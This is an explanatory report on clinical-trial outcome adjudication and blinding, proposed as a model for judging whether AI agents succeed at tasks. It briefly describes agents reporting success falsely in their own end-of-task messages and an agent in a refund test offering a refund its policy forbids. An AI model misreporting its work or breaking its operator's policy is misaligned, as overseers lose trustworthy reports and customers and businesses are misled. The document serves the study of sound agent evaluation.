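# Independent outcome adjudication as a model for judging AI agent success

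## What is outcome adjudication, and how is an AI agent's success judged today?

In outcome adjudication, people who neither produced nor reported the outcomes classify them using written criteria. It is routine in large clinical trials, especially in heart disease. *Central adjudication of serious adverse events did not affect trial's safety results*, a paper on a stroke trial, states that over 80% of cardiovascular trials use it. Some universities run it as an ongoing service. The Duke Clinical Research Institute in North Carolina has had an adjudication group since 1998, and the institute's May 2026 brochure, *Clinical Events Classification*, lists 90 adjudicators and more than 550,000 completed adjudications.

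A similar need has arisen with AI agents, which are AI models that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as files, databases or a browser. Agents now handle work like customer refunds, and someone has to decide whether each task succeeded. Often the agent itself reports the result, or the company that sells it counts the successes. How much clinical adjudication can teach us about judging agents depends on how closely the clinical setting matches theirs.

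### A suspected heart attack

Suppose researchers want to know whether a new drug prevents heart attacks. In a randomised trial, they randomly assign patients to the drug or to a comparison such as a placebo, so that any differences between the two groups at the start are due to chance. They choose an endpoint in advance, which is the outcome they will use to judge the drug, in this case a heart attack. At each hospital, a clinician called the investigator treats or follows the patients and reports what happens to them. Where possible, the trial is double-blind, meaning that neither patients nor investigators know who received the drug. More generally, blinding means withholding any information that could sway an assessor's verdict.

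When a trial investigator reports that a patient with chest pain had a heart attack, an adjudication committee may reject the report. Fanaroff, Haque and colleagues (2020), in *Methods for safety and endpoint ascertainment*, give three reasons for this. The patient may have had a related but less serious condition, such as unstable angina, or the pain may have had another cause, such as pneumonia. In other cases a heart attack probably did occur, but the records contain too little evidence to meet the trial's definition. Committees reject about a quarter of the events that hospitals report. In two trials the group examined, the rates were 26.2% and 44.1%, counting strokes, deaths and other outcomes as well as heart attacks. These are not the investigators' error rates, because some of the rejected events probably did occur but were poorly documented.

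Death from any cause needs no adjudication, as Farb and Zuckerman (2017) of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug and device regulator, note in *Clinical event adjudication in cardiovascular device trials*. A heart attack is harder to judge because the diagnosis rests on several kinds of evidence that clinicians weigh differently. Even investigators with similar training at the same hospital can legitimately disagree about one, according to Seltzer, Turner and colleagues (2015) in *Centralized adjudication of cardiovascular end points in cardiovascular and noncardiovascular pharmacologic trials*, and running a trial across many countries adds to the variation. Farb and Zuckerman also list sources of bias: an investigator may already favour one treatment, face pressure from the hospital's quality programme, or work where a more serious diagnosis brings in more money.

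### How a committee reaches its verdict

An adjudication committee is a central panel of experts that classifies outcomes across all sites of a trial. There is no agreed best procedure for these committees (Held, 2018, *When do we need clinical endpoint adjudication in clinical trials?*), but the large centres work in much the same way.

Adjudication starts with a charter, a document that defines the outcomes before the committee sees any cases. The definition of a heart attack typically combines symptoms, changes in the heart's electrical trace, and a rise and fall in the blood levels of certain proteins that damaged heart muscle releases. Seltzer and colleagues want the charter to also specify how staff will find cases, what goes into each file, which missing documents make a case impossible to assess, and whether a decision takes a majority or a unanimous vote.

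The next step is detection. A committee that sees only what investigators report can correct a false alarm but cannot find a heart attack that nobody reported. Seltzer and colleagues therefore recommend searching the trial's data widely for trigger terms, medications and laboratory results. The patient with chest pain would then reach the committee even if the investigator had written down only "chest pain". In *Cardiovascular safety for once-weekly dulaglutide in type 2 diabetes*, an analysis of nine trials of a diabetes drug, staff searched the trial databases for unreported events, and adjudicators could add others they noticed. *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?*, a systematic review, found that some committees assess only reported events, some add a further subset, and others assess every participant.

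Once a case is open, an endpoint office collects the source documents: hospital notes, electrical traces, laboratory reports and images of the arteries. Farb and Zuckerman include the timing of each blood test and the laboratory's own reference values, which a reviewer needs to interpret the result. The office checks that the file is complete and sends it to the reviewers.

Before that, staff remove clues to the treatment from the records. This matters most in an open-label trial, where patients and investigators know who is receiving what. Under the protocol of one such trial, *Aspirin to target arterial events in chronic kidney disease (ATTACK)*, staff collect and redact records when they are notified of a suspected event. Redaction has limits. AROMI, a trial of a faster way to rule out heart attacks, gives its committee full access to cardiac records, and its organisers expected that the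 allocation would sometimes be obvious, according to *A multicentre, randomized, controlled open-label trial to compare an Accelerated Rule-Out protocol*.

Two experts then review the file, usually without conferring. Seltzer and colleagues favour independent votes because a dominating personality can otherwise sway the other reviewers. If the two experts agree, the case is closed; otherwise, the next step depends on the charter. *Centrally adjudicated vs. investigator-reported outcomes in randomized heart failure trials* (Wandel, Desai and colleagues, 2024) analysed seven trials in which the full committee discussed these disagreements and its chair broke any tie. In *Rationale and design of ‘discontinuing statins in multimorbid older adults’*, one reviewer explains their choice in detail and the other considers the explanation. If they still disagree, a third reviewer who does not know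 the earlier verdicts decides.

The trial's analysis uses the final classification, even if the investigator first reported something different. At a workshop summarised in DCRI's *Clinical Endpoint Classification and Adjudication* (2021), the cardiologist Chris O'Connor objected that committees lack bedside information that never reaches the forms or source documents.

### A refund request

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests how an AI agent serves customers of a simulated shop or airline. The agent reads and changes a database by calling tools, and it must follow the company's written policy. A second AI model plays the customer.

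*LedgerAgent* (2026) follows one task from the test's successor, τ²-bench. A customer wants to return a $989.70 tablet and have the money go to a credit card. But the customer paid with a gift card, and the shop's policy allows a refund only to the original payment method or to a gift card already in the customer's profile. The agent offers to refund the credit card, and the customer agrees, even though the policy forbids it. The LedgerAgent system checks the proposed change, detects the mistake, and sends the agent back to correct it.

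An agent's trajectory is the full record of its messages, tool calls and tool results. The end state is the condition of the database, files or other surroundings after the agent stops. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, illustrates the difference with a flight booking in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. The agent may write "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

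Even a check of the end state can leave the outcome uncertain. *AgentEval* (2026) describes a check on a similar shop return that covers the order's status, the returned items and the chosen refund method. It notes that a correct result does not establish that any money moved. In τ-bench, the order's status after a successful return is only "return requested". If the end state is unavailable, the *AgentEval* checker returns "unknown" instead of a failure, much as a committee sets aside a case with missing records.

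### Where verdicts on agents come from

A verdict on the tablet refund could come from the agent, an automatic check, a judge model, the customer or an outside expert.

The agent's own report takes no extra work to obtain, since most agents end a task with a message about what they have done. If the agent reports a refund but the end state shows none, the result is a false success. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) explains that self-assessment is weak even with good instructions, because the agent judges its work with the same bias that shaped it, and because no instruction in its prompt can reopen the task once the agent has stopped.

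An automatic check compares the end state with a target. In τ-bench, a program awards one point if the final database is identical to the one the test's designers prepared and the agent's messages contain the required facts, and zero otherwise. Human judgement enters earlier, when someone writes the target, although *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) credits this method with eliminating subjectivity. Yao and colleagues ran each shop task more than 40 times to find ambiguous instructions, but they still say a pass may be necessary but not sufficient, because an agent could file a return without the confirmation the policy requires. The check can also fail an agent that serves the customer well. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task as written after finding a loophole in the policy that served the customer better. A real shop also has no prepared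 target for a new request.

A judge model is an AI model used to decide whether an agent succeeded. In *ClawBench* (2026), a test of everyday online tasks, the judge model receives the instruction and its constraints, a human's trajectory for the same task, the agent's trajectory and, where available, the data that the agent tried to submit. Other judge models gather evidence themselves. The one in *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) inspects the workspace after the agent has stopped. For example, if the task was to export a document as a PDF, it opens the PDF and compares it with the original.

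Users have evidence that nobody else has, such as whether the money arrived. Yao and colleagues say that users usually judge whether a problem is solved, while domain experts judge whether the agent followed the rules. In the tablet example, the customer would have been happy with the forbidden refund, so one judgment cannot replace the other. Anthropic describes user feedback as sparse, self-selected and skewed towards severe problems.

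The outside expert is the closest equivalent to a committee member. For *BIABench* (2026), a test of agents that analyse microscope images, an expert reviewed copies of 20 runs from which the researchers had removed all of the judge model's decisions. Anthropic considers expert review the gold standard for quality, but says it is slow and expensive and suggests using it mainly for subjective work and for calibrating judge models.

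### How the roles correspond

| In a trial | In a deployment | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | Agent | Well, except that the agent also reports its own results |
| Patient | One task, such as the tablet refund | Uncertain: the customer behind the task may also judge it |
| Investigator | The agent, or staff who monitor it | Uncertain |
| Sponsor, usually the drug's maker | Company that sells the agent | Well, though the business that uses the agent has a stake too |
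| Endpoint | Success at the task | Well, if someone defined success beforehand |
| Charter | Task specification and scoring rules | Partly: these seldom cover how to find cases or settle disagreements |
| Source documents | Trajectory and end state | Well, if the records are complete and the agent cannot alter them |
| Comparison group | Another agent, an older version or human staff | Uncertain: often there is none |
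| Adjudication committee | Outside experts, perhaps judge models | Uncertain: few deployments have one |

The investigator is the hardest clinical trial role to match in agent evaluation. Unlike a drug, an agent reports its own results at the end of nearly every task, so it is both the treatment and the reporter, and nobody can blind it to which agent it is. The staff who monitor an agent are a better match, but they often work for the company that sells or uses it, while an investigator usually works for a hospital.

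The missing comparison group changes what errors do. An assessor's false-positive rate is the share of non-events judged to be events, and the false-negative rate is the share of events judged to be non-events. For agents the event is success, so passing the forbidden refund would be a false positive. Kahan, Feagan and Jairath (2017), in *A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials*, show that when both rates are the same in each treatment group, the measured difference between the groups equals the true difference multiplied by

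1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate.

If both rates are 5%, a true difference of 20 percentage points appears as 18, and if both are 15%, it appears as 14. The drug looks less effective than it is, but a drug with no effect would not appear to have one.

A judge's errors can make a single success rate too high or too low. Suppose an agent properly completes 60 of 100 refunds, and the judge has a false-positive rate of 20% and a false-negative rate of 5%. The judge passes 57 of the 60 good refunds and 8 of the 40 bad ones, for a measured success rate of 65%. If the judge errs more often for one agent than for another, which is called differential misclassification, a comparison between the two can also be wrong in either direction.

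True outcomes are often unknown, so researchers also measure whether assessors agree with each other. Raw agreement is misleadingly high when most cases have the same answer. Suppose two reviewers each pass 90 of 100 tasks and give the same verdict on 90. They would be expected to agree on 82 by chance alone. Kappa divides their agreement beyond chance, 8 tasks, by the maximum possible beyond chance, 18 tasks, which gives about 0.44. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. ClawBench reports raw agreement between its judge model and a human reviewer on 153 tasks.

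### Proposals to borrow from medicine

Nobody appears to have proposed applying the whole clinical practice, from charter to final classification, to agents. Several groups have adopted parts of it. For *Claw-Eval* (2026), blinded human annotators ruled on 27 cases in which one grading system had found a safety or robustness failure and another had missed it, and on 100 cases in which the two systems agreed. In *HAS-Bench* (2026), pairs of reviewers label samples of a judge model's verdicts, and a third person settles disagreements. *EnvOS* (2026) uses the vocabulary of a trial, with endpoints, arms and thresholds registered in advance, and has a separate scorer that matched the main evaluator on all 24 counted runs. *When Agent Metrics Measure Different Things* (2026) comes closer to a full trial design. Its primary outcome is independently verified completion, and it calibrates automated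 judges against blinded human or state-based adjudication, but its authors had not run the studies they outlined.

The broader proposals mostly build on something other than adjudication committees. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) draws partly on clinical research, but for experiments on how much AI helps its users. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) argues for outside evaluators by noting that drug companies cannot approve their own drugs, which likens evaluators to regulators more than to committees. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) builds on auditing and proposes grading an auditor's independence instead of trusting a declaration of it.

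*Thumb on the scale* (2026) comes closest to fully applying outcome adjudication to AI agents. It draws on military wargames, in which an adjudicator decides the result of each move, and matches each habit of wargame adjudicators with a problem in AI judging. It recommends panels of judges that report their disagreements, abstention as a separate verdict, and an audit by someone who did not write the scoring rules, among other measures. Most of these recommendations remain untested.

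## How far does knowing the treatment sway an investigator's judgement?

Trials blind their assessors because someone who knows which patients received a new treatment might see more improvement in them. The most direct test is to have two assessors judge the same patients and tell only one of them which treatment each patient received. Few trials have done this, but together they indicate how large the bias can be.

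### Two neurologists for every patient

*The impact of blinding on the results* (Noseworthy, Ebers and colleagues, 1994, reprinted in 2001) describes a Canadian trial of this kind in multiple sclerosis, a disease that damages nerves in the brain and spinal cord. One group of patients received two drugs that suppress the immune system, cyclophosphamide and prednisone. Another received the same drugs plus weekly plasma exchange, in which a machine removes and replaces the liquid part of the blood. A third received placebos and a sham plasma exchange. Two neurologists examined every patient at each assessment, and only one of them knew the patient's treatment.

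The blinded neurologists' scores showed no benefit from either treatment, but the unblinded neurologists' scores showed a statistically significant benefit in the plasma exchange group at 6, 12 and 24 months. Without blinding, the investigators could have concluded that an ineffective treatment worked. The patients' own beliefs are unlikely to explain the difference, because those who correctly guessed their treatment fared no differently from those who did not.

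Researchers often cite this trial, but Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012) warn in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* that it may be atypical. The apparent benefit was inconsistent over time and appeared in only one of the two treatment groups. To measure the usual size of the bias, they collected every trial they could find in which blinded and unblinded assessors had judged the same outcome.

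### The ratio of odds ratios

Their main measure is the ratio of odds ratios. Suppose a trial gives 100 patients with leg ulcers a new dressing and another 100 a standard one. A blinded assessor finds 40 unhealed ulcers in the first group and 50 in the second. The odds of failure are 40/60, or 0.67, with the new dressing and 50/50, or 1, with the standard one. The odds ratio is the first divided by the second, or 0.67, and any value below 1 favours the new dressing.

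The unblinded assessor agrees about the standard dressing but finds only 30 unhealed ulcers with the new one. The odds are now 30/70, and the odds ratio is 0.43. The ratio of odds ratios compares the two assessors:

unblinded odds ratio ÷ blinded odds ratio = 0.43 ÷ 0.67 = 0.64

A ratio of 1 means that the assessors agree on the effect, and a ratio below 1 means that the unblinded assessor judges the treatment more effective than the blinded assessor does. Researchers call 0.64 an exaggeration of 36%, but this percentage refers to the odds ratio and can understate the practical difference. In this example, the new dressing prevents 10 failures per 100 patients according to the blinded assessor and 20 according to the unblinded one.

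### What the paired assessments show

The 2012 review covers outcomes with two possible values, such as whether a fracture has healed. The same group later studied rating scales in *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* (2013) and the time until an event in *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes* (2014).

| Type of outcome | Trials pooled | Difference between unblinded and blinded assessors (95% interval) |
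|---|---|---|
| Two possible values | 21 | Ratio of odds ratios 0.64 (0.43 to 0.96) |
| Rating scale | 16 | Effect larger by 0.23 standard deviations (0.06 to 0.40) |
| Time to an event | 7 | Ratio of hazard ratios 0.73 (0.57 to 0.93) |

The 95% interval is the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. Trials with both kinds of assessor rarely publish both results. Of the 25 that qualified for the 2012 review, only six had published usable figures, and the reviewers obtained another 15 sets from the trials' authors and the FDA's website. The reviewers who rated each trial for possible flaws were also blinded, working from copies with the comparison between assessors blanked out.

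On rating scales, blinded assessors found an average treatment effect of 0.34 standard deviations (the standard deviation measures how widely patients' scores spread). Unblinded assessors found an effect 0.23 standard deviations larger, which made the treatments look 68% more effective, although the interval for that percentage runs from 14% to 230%.

The result for time to an event needs more caution. A hazard ratio compares how quickly events occur in two groups, and the figure of 0.73 leaves out four trials in cytomegalovirus retinitis, an eye infection. Those trials compared a new oral form of a drug with the older intravenous form, and their unblinded assessors tended to favour the intravenous form, with a ratio of 1.33 (0.98 to 1.82). All 11 trials together give 0.88 (0.69 to 1.12), which is compatible with no bias. Separating the two sets makes sense if the assessors trusted an infusion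 more than an oral drug. But 0.73 then applies only to trials in which assessors expect the new treatment to do better, and an average across all trials can hide biases in opposite directions.

In the 2012 review, unblinded assessors counted 984 treatment failures where blinded assessors counted 1,335. They counted 35% fewer failures than blinded assessors among patients on the new treatment, and 18% fewer in the control group. Undercounting failures more in the new treatment group is a form of differential misclassification, and it can make a useless treatment look effective.

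In the median trial, reclassifying two or three patients, about 3% of those assessed, would have removed the difference between the blinded and unblinded assessors. In the multiple sclerosis trial, reclassifying two of the 140 patients would have been enough. The two kinds of assessor typically disagreed about far more patients, 22% in the median trial with data on this, so most of their disagreements apparently cancelled out.

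High agreement between assessors is therefore poor evidence that they are unbiased. The largest bias in the 2013 review came from a trial of wrinkle fillers that used a scale with excellent agreement between assessors (0.87, where 1 is perfect). Similarly, a judge model that agrees with a human reviewer on most tasks could still be biased if the disagreements mostly favour one agent.

The wrinkle trial also shows a weakness in these comparisons. The unblinded investigators looked at the patients' faces, while the blinded ones looked at photographs. If photographs show less detail, they could shrink the measured effect even if nobody was biased. In the ten trials of the 2013 review where the two assessors used different procedures, the unblinded assessors' effect was larger by 0.30 standard deviations. In the six where both used the same procedure, it was larger by only 0.09, and the interval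 included zero. Hróbjartsson and colleagues did not think that differences in procedure explained their result, and the intervals for the two sets overlap, but the evidence of bias is weaker in the trials that used the same procedure, which are the better test of it.

A later analysis by Salazar, Moustgaard, Hróbjartsson and colleagues covers 9,451 patients in 66 trials, three times as many trials as the 2012 review. Its ratio of odds ratios is 0.71, so the estimated bias is somewhat smaller than in that review but still substantial.

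### Comparing one trial with another

Most trials have only one kind of assessor, so researchers also compare trials that blinded their assessors with trials that did not. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020) reports the MetaBLIND study, which used meta-analyses from Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. A meta-analysis pools the results of trials on the same question. The researchers compared blinded and unblinded trials within each meta-analysis, then averaged the differences.

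For assessors of subjective outcomes, the researchers analysed 46 meta-analyses with 397 trials and found a ratio of odds ratios of 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18). On average, trials with unblinded assessors did not report larger effects. The interval is compatible with a modest average bias, but not with one as large as the paired assessments suggest. The result surprised the researchers, whose team again included Hróbjartsson. They recommend that trials keep blinding assessors until someone has repeated the study.

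*The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) combined the 47 studies then available. For outcomes with two possible values, 12 studies of unblinded assessors that compared different trials gave a ratio of 0.82 (0.71 to 0.96), so comparisons between trials can find a bias too. Three studies that compared assessors within the same trials gave 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92), a much smaller bias than the 2012 review's 0.64. The only study that adjusted for other differences between the trials gave 1.04 (0.88 to 1.22). That study is almost certainly MetaBLIND, since it has the same 46 meta-analyses and 397 trials.

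Pitre and colleagues conclude that unblinded assessors probably exaggerate benefits. They have moderate confidence in the comparisons within trials, low confidence in those between trials, and very low confidence in the adjusted result.

### Why the two methods can disagree

Trials that blind their assessors also tend to differ from other trials in other ways. In MetaBLIND, trials with blinded assessors had three times the odds of having properly concealed the next patient's allocation, which stops anyone from steering patients into a particular group. Poor concealment tends to exaggerate benefits, so it should have made the unblinded trials look more favourable. It therefore cannot explain why MetaBLIND found no difference, and adjusting for it barely changed the result.

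The comparison could have missed assessor bias if something else made unblinded trials report smaller benefits. Moustgaard and colleagues suggest that pragmatic trials, which accept a wide range of patients and do little to make them follow the treatment, may blind less often and find smaller effects. Suppose the true odds ratio is 0.60 in tightly controlled trials with blinded assessors and 0.75 in pragmatic trials with unblinded ones. If the unblinded assessors' bias multiplies the odds ratio by 0.8, the pragmatic trials will also report 0.60, and the comparison will show no bias even though every unblinded assessor was biased.

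Mistakes about which trials were blinded would also push the ratio towards 1, as would blinding that failed during a trial. MetaBLIND could only use meta-analyses that contained both blinded and unblinded trials, so its results don't cover fields where every trial blinds its assessors because researchers consider it essential.

Comparing a blinded and an unblinded assessor of the same patients avoids most of these problems, but the trials that do this may not be typical. Fifteen of the 21 in the 2012 review tested surgery or another procedure. An unblinded assessor might also behave differently when a blinded colleague is judging the same patients. The paired assessments are better evidence that knowing the treatment can bias an assessor, but MetaBLIND is a reason to doubt that the bias is as large in ordinary trials.

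### Open-label cancer trials

Cancer trials offer many more paired assessments. These trials are often open-label, and US and European regulators recommend that blinded central reviewers check the local investigators' readings of tumours. *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* (Funada, Luo and colleagues, 2023) compared the central and local assessments in 114 trial reports.

The ratio of hazard ratios was 0.95 (0.91 to 0.98) for progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies. A hazard ratio of 0.60 from the central reviewers would therefore become 0.57 from the investigators. The ratio of odds ratios was 1.00 (0.91 to 1.09) for the response rate, the share of patients whose tumours shrink by a set amount. This indicates no bias on average. Earlier cancer studies had also given inconsistent results.

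These comparisons are within trials, so differences between trials cannot explain the small effect. The effect may be small because cancer investigators measure tumours under detailed standard criteria, which leave less to personal judgement than a rating of wrinkles or wound healing does.

Missing results could also have made the 5% estimate of bias too low, if the trials with the largest disagreements were the least likely to publish both results. Among trials that used both kinds of assessor, only 62% reported both results for progression-free survival and 54% for response rate. Funada and colleagues sent 121 emails asking for details and received sufficient data from one author. In 42 of the 114 reports, it was also unclear whether the central reviewers were blinded, and a central reviewer who knows the treatment may share the investigator's bias.

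### Hope, interest and clues in the record

Assessors' greater leniency towards patients who received a new treatment is consistent with hope that the treatment works. Such hope also explains why the bias can reverse when assessors have more faith in the older treatment, as it did in the retinitis trials. Hróbjartsson and colleagues add that conscientious assessors may overcompensate for a bias they expect in themselves and so favour the control group. Neither the size nor the direction of the bias is predictable in a single trial, so subtracting the average bias can't correct a trial's result.

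Personal or financial interest is harder to detect. In the 2012 and 2013 reviews, the researchers scored how involved each unblinded assessor was in the trial, as a rough guide to how much that assessor wanted it to succeed. The score did not predict the size of the bias, but with so few trials only a strong relationship would have shown up. Industry funding may be linked to more bias. In the 2013 review the difference was 0.28 standard deviations in industry-funded trials and 0.13 in the others, though the intervals overlapped. Salazar and colleagues also found more bias in industry-funded trials. However, industry funding does not show what an individual assessor wanted.

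Clues in the record can bias assessors despite attempts to blind them. In some bone surgery trials, X-rays showed ceramic material that gave away the treatment, and the 2012 review excluded such cases. A record can also pass on someone else's bias without revealing the treatment. *Reducing bias in open-label trials where blinded outcome assessment is not feasible* gives the example of a blinded committee that works from an unblinded researcher's summary of each event. If the researcher plays down symptoms in patients on the new drug, the committee will judge those patients too favourably.

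A study of side effects suggests that this earlier stage can matter more than the assessor. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* compared 858 trials and found no difference between those with blinded and unblinded outcome assessors, with a ratio of odds ratios of 1.00 (0.94 to 1.07). It did find a difference when patients or healthcare providers knew the treatment. But it compared different trials, so it has the same weaknesses as MetaBLIND.

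### Which outcomes are most exposed

The bias should be largest for outcomes that depend most on the assessor's judgement, and the paired assessments suggest that it is. In the 2012 review, the ratio of odds ratios was 0.55 (0.32 to 0.95) for clearly subjective outcomes, such as a patient's overall improvement, and 0.93 (0.56 to 1.54) for moderately subjective ones. In the 2013 review, the corresponding differences were 0.29 and 0.04 standard deviations.

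This pattern is plausible but unproven. Neither review found a statistically significant relationship between subjectivity and bias, and neither included clearly objective outcomes such as death. The MetaBLIND estimates went in the opposite direction, from 0.94 for the least subjective outcomes to 1.10 for the most subjective, with wide intervals. Page, Higgins and colleagues (2016) conclude in *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* that bias from flaws in trial design is generally greatest for subjective outcomes. But their estimate for unblinded assessors is the 0.64 from the 2012 review, so it adds no independent support.

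Diagnosing a heart attack relies partly on blood tests, so its subjectivity lies somewhere in the middle. The heart trials in the 2012 and 2013 reviews mostly graded the severity of angina, which is more subjective. The 2012 review also left out committees that check unblinded clinicians' reports, because such committees often know the clinician's verdict or see only the reported events. Its estimate therefore applies to unblinded assessors who decide the outcome themselves, and does not measure how much bias a committee would remove.

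Trials seem to blind assessors no more often for subjective outcomes than for objective ones. Kahan, Rehal and Cro (2015), in *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials*, examined 125 open trials from four leading journals whose main outcome needed an assessor. Only 26% said that the assessor was blinded, and about half gave no information. Blinding was reported in 24% of trials where the outcome was a rating and 30% where it was read directly from an instrument. Some fields do better. In *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions*, all 18 trials that relied on an assessor's ratings reported blinding.

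Who assessed the outcome made a much larger difference. Among open trials, 71% of those with an independent assessor reported blinding, compared with 24% of those that relied on a carer or physician. Open trials need independent assessors more than double-blind trials do, but they used them no more often (17% against 18%).

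## Do adjudication committees change the results of trials?

On average, review by a blinded committee does not change a trial's estimated treatment effect, although it often should if knowing the treatment biases investigators. Committees overturn many individual verdicts, in some trials more than a third of those for a given outcome, but the comparison between treatments usually comes out almost the same. Exceptions include two large heart trials in which a result was statistically significant by either the investigators' count or the committee's, but not both.

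### The average across trials

The largest comparison is Cochrane's *Comparison of central adjudication of outcomes and onsite outcome assessment*, a 2016 review of 47 trials with 275,078 patients. In each trial, site assessors and a committee both judged the same subjective outcome. The pooled ratio of odds ratios (the site assessors' odds ratio divided by the committee's) was 1.00 (0.97 to 1.04), so any average difference is probably small.

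The reviewers also grouped the trials by whether the site assessors knew which treatment participants received and by who identified the events that the committee judged.

| Site assessors | Who identified the committee's cases | Trials | Ratio of odds ratios (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded | Any method | 35 | 1.00 (0.96 to 1.04) |
| Unblinded | The site assessors | 10 | 1.11 (0.96 to 1.27) |
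| Unblinded | Someone independent of them | 2 | 0.76 (0.48 to 1.12) |

Three quarters of the trials had blinded site assessors, so their committees had no bias of this kind to correct. The last row comes closest to directly comparing unblinded assessors with independent ones, and its ratio is not far from the 0.64 that Hróbjartsson and colleagues found in paired assessments. But that ratio comes from two trials, and its confidence interval includes 1. Cochrane reports a statistically significant difference between the three groups (P = 0.03), although their intervals overlap a good deal. The reviewers conclude that committees may matter most when site assessors are unblinded and the risk of misclassification is high.

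Stroke trials give a similar average. *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?* draws on 15 trials that had both kinds of assessment. Across the 14 whose outcome was stroke, alone or combined with other events, the ratio was 1.02 (0.95 to 1.10). Six of the 15 had unblinded investigators, but the ratio did not appear to depend on blinding. Another 74 stroke trials might have qualified but supplied no data, so the 15 may not be typical.

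### Many changed verdicts, the same result

Individual trials show that a committee can overturn hundreds of verdicts without changing the result. ADVANCE enrolled 11,140 people with type 2 diabetes in 20 countries and tested two treatments at once. It compared blood pressure drugs with placebo in a double-blind design, and intensive with standard blood sugar control in an open-label design with a blinded committee. The same sites and committee handled both comparisons.

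*Effects of the Endpoint Adjudication Process on the Results* (Hata, Arima and colleagues, 2013) reports that investigators recorded a main outcome, such as a heart attack, a stroke or kidney damage, in 2,443 patients. The adjudication committee confirmed 2,077 of these (85%). It also searched the trial's data for events that the investigators had missed or misclassified, and added 48 more.

The table compares the results of ADVANCE with those of three stroke trials. POINT tested clopidogrel, a drug that prevents blood clots, in patients already taking aspirin. In REVASCAT and MR CLEAN, assessors scored patients' disability 90 days after a stroke. Values below 1 favour the new treatment.

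| Trial | Investigators blinded? | Result from site assessors (95% interval) | Result from committee (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADVANCE, blood pressure | Yes | 0.92 (0.85 to 1.01) | 0.91 (0.83 to 1.00) |
| ADVANCE, blood sugar | No | 0.92 (0.85 to 0.99) | 0.90 (0.82 to 0.98) |
| POINT | Yes | 0.76 (0.60 to 0.95) | 0.75 (0.59 to 0.95) |
| REVASCAT | No | 0.50 (0.30 to 0.83) | 0.57 (0.35 to 0.95) |
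| MR CLEAN | No | 0.63 (0.45 to 0.86) | 0.60 (0.45 to 0.83) |

In the open part of ADVANCE, the unblinded investigators found slightly less benefit than the committee did, so there is no sign that they favoured intensive treatment. Their results may have been close partly because the committee knew each investigator's diagnosis when it made its own, and partly because many outcomes depended on scans or laboratory values.

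According to Farrant, Easton and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of the End Point Adjudication Process on the Results*, investigators in the POINT trial recorded a main outcome in 129 patients on clopidogrel and 170 on placebo. The committee's totals were 121 and 160, both about 6% lower, so the ratio between the two groups barely changed.

This protects only the comparison between groups. In ADVANCE, the committee's final count was 13% lower than the investigators' count. That is a large correction for anyone who needs the rate itself, such as an AI agent's success rate.

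Agreement also depends on the outcome. In POINT, investigators and the committee agreed on 94% of heart attacks and 91% of strokes caused by a clot, but on only 78% of major bleeds. They agreed on 58% of deaths from blocked blood vessels, mainly because the investigators' form did not offer that option. In ADVANCE, the committee rejected 27% of non-fatal strokes but only 8% of deaths from heart and circulatory disease, and it added 95 such deaths that investigators had attributed to other or unknown causes. In ENOS, another stroke trial, assessors and the committee agreed in 54% of cases on whether the treatment had caused a side effect (kappa 0.31).

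A trial's conclusion can stay the same even when local and central assessors often disagree. *Impact of central adjudication of the score on the modified Rankin Scale* describes a stroke trial in nine European countries where the two gave different disability scores in 25.8% of cases. None of the three treatments had a clear effect by either set of scores. For one treatment, however, the odds ratio was 0.73 (0.54 to 1.00) with local scores and 0.84 (0.62 to 1.14) with central scores, so only the local result came close to statistical significance.

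### Events that investigators never reported

GLOBAL LEADERS was an open-label trial of drugs that prevent clots in patients with a stent, a small tube that holds an artery open. It relied almost entirely on investigators' reports. For a substudy called GLASSY, researchers had a blinded committee judge outcomes for 7,585 patients at the 20 sites that had recruited the most patients. They also searched the trial's forms for events that investigators had not reported.

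*Comparison of Investigator-Reported and Clinical Event Committee–Adjudicated Outcome Events in GLASSY* (Leonardi, 2021) reports that the committee confirmed 2,103 events, 377 of which (18%) came only from this search. Investigators had not reported these 377 events, most of which were bleeds. The investigators and the committee each counted 288 heart attacks, but only 232 were the same events. The committee rejected 56 of the investigators' heart attacks and accepted 56 that they had not reported.

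Leonardi recommends routine adjudication on this evidence. But the treatment effects were generally in the same direction whether events were counted by investigators or by the committee, and none differed significantly between the two counts. Some outcomes were rare enough that a moderate difference could have gone undetected. The committee confirmed only 95 strokes, for example. The raw agreement of 59% to 77%, depending on the outcome, also understates the investigators' accuracy, because it covers only suspected events and excludes the thousands of patients in whom neither side suspected one.

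These agreement figures are calculated as if the committee's verdict were correct, but two committees can also disagree. In *Re‐adjudication of the Trial Evaluating Cardiovascular Outcomes with Sitagliptin (TECOS)*, a second committee reviewed 998 possible hospitalisations for heart failure from a trial of a diabetes drug. It agreed with the first committee on 82.7% (kappa about 0.60). The comparison between drug and placebo was again nearly identical whichever committee's verdicts were used.

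### Strict criteria and missing documents

Wandel and colleagues found that committees in seven double-blind trials confirmed between 87.9% and 99.2% of the deaths that investigators had attributed to cardiovascular causes, and between 61.6% and 88.0% of heart failure hospitalisations. Heart failure, in which the heart cannot pump enough blood for the body's needs, can be hard to establish as the reason for a hospital stay because its symptoms, such as breathlessness and swollen legs, overlap with those of other diseases.

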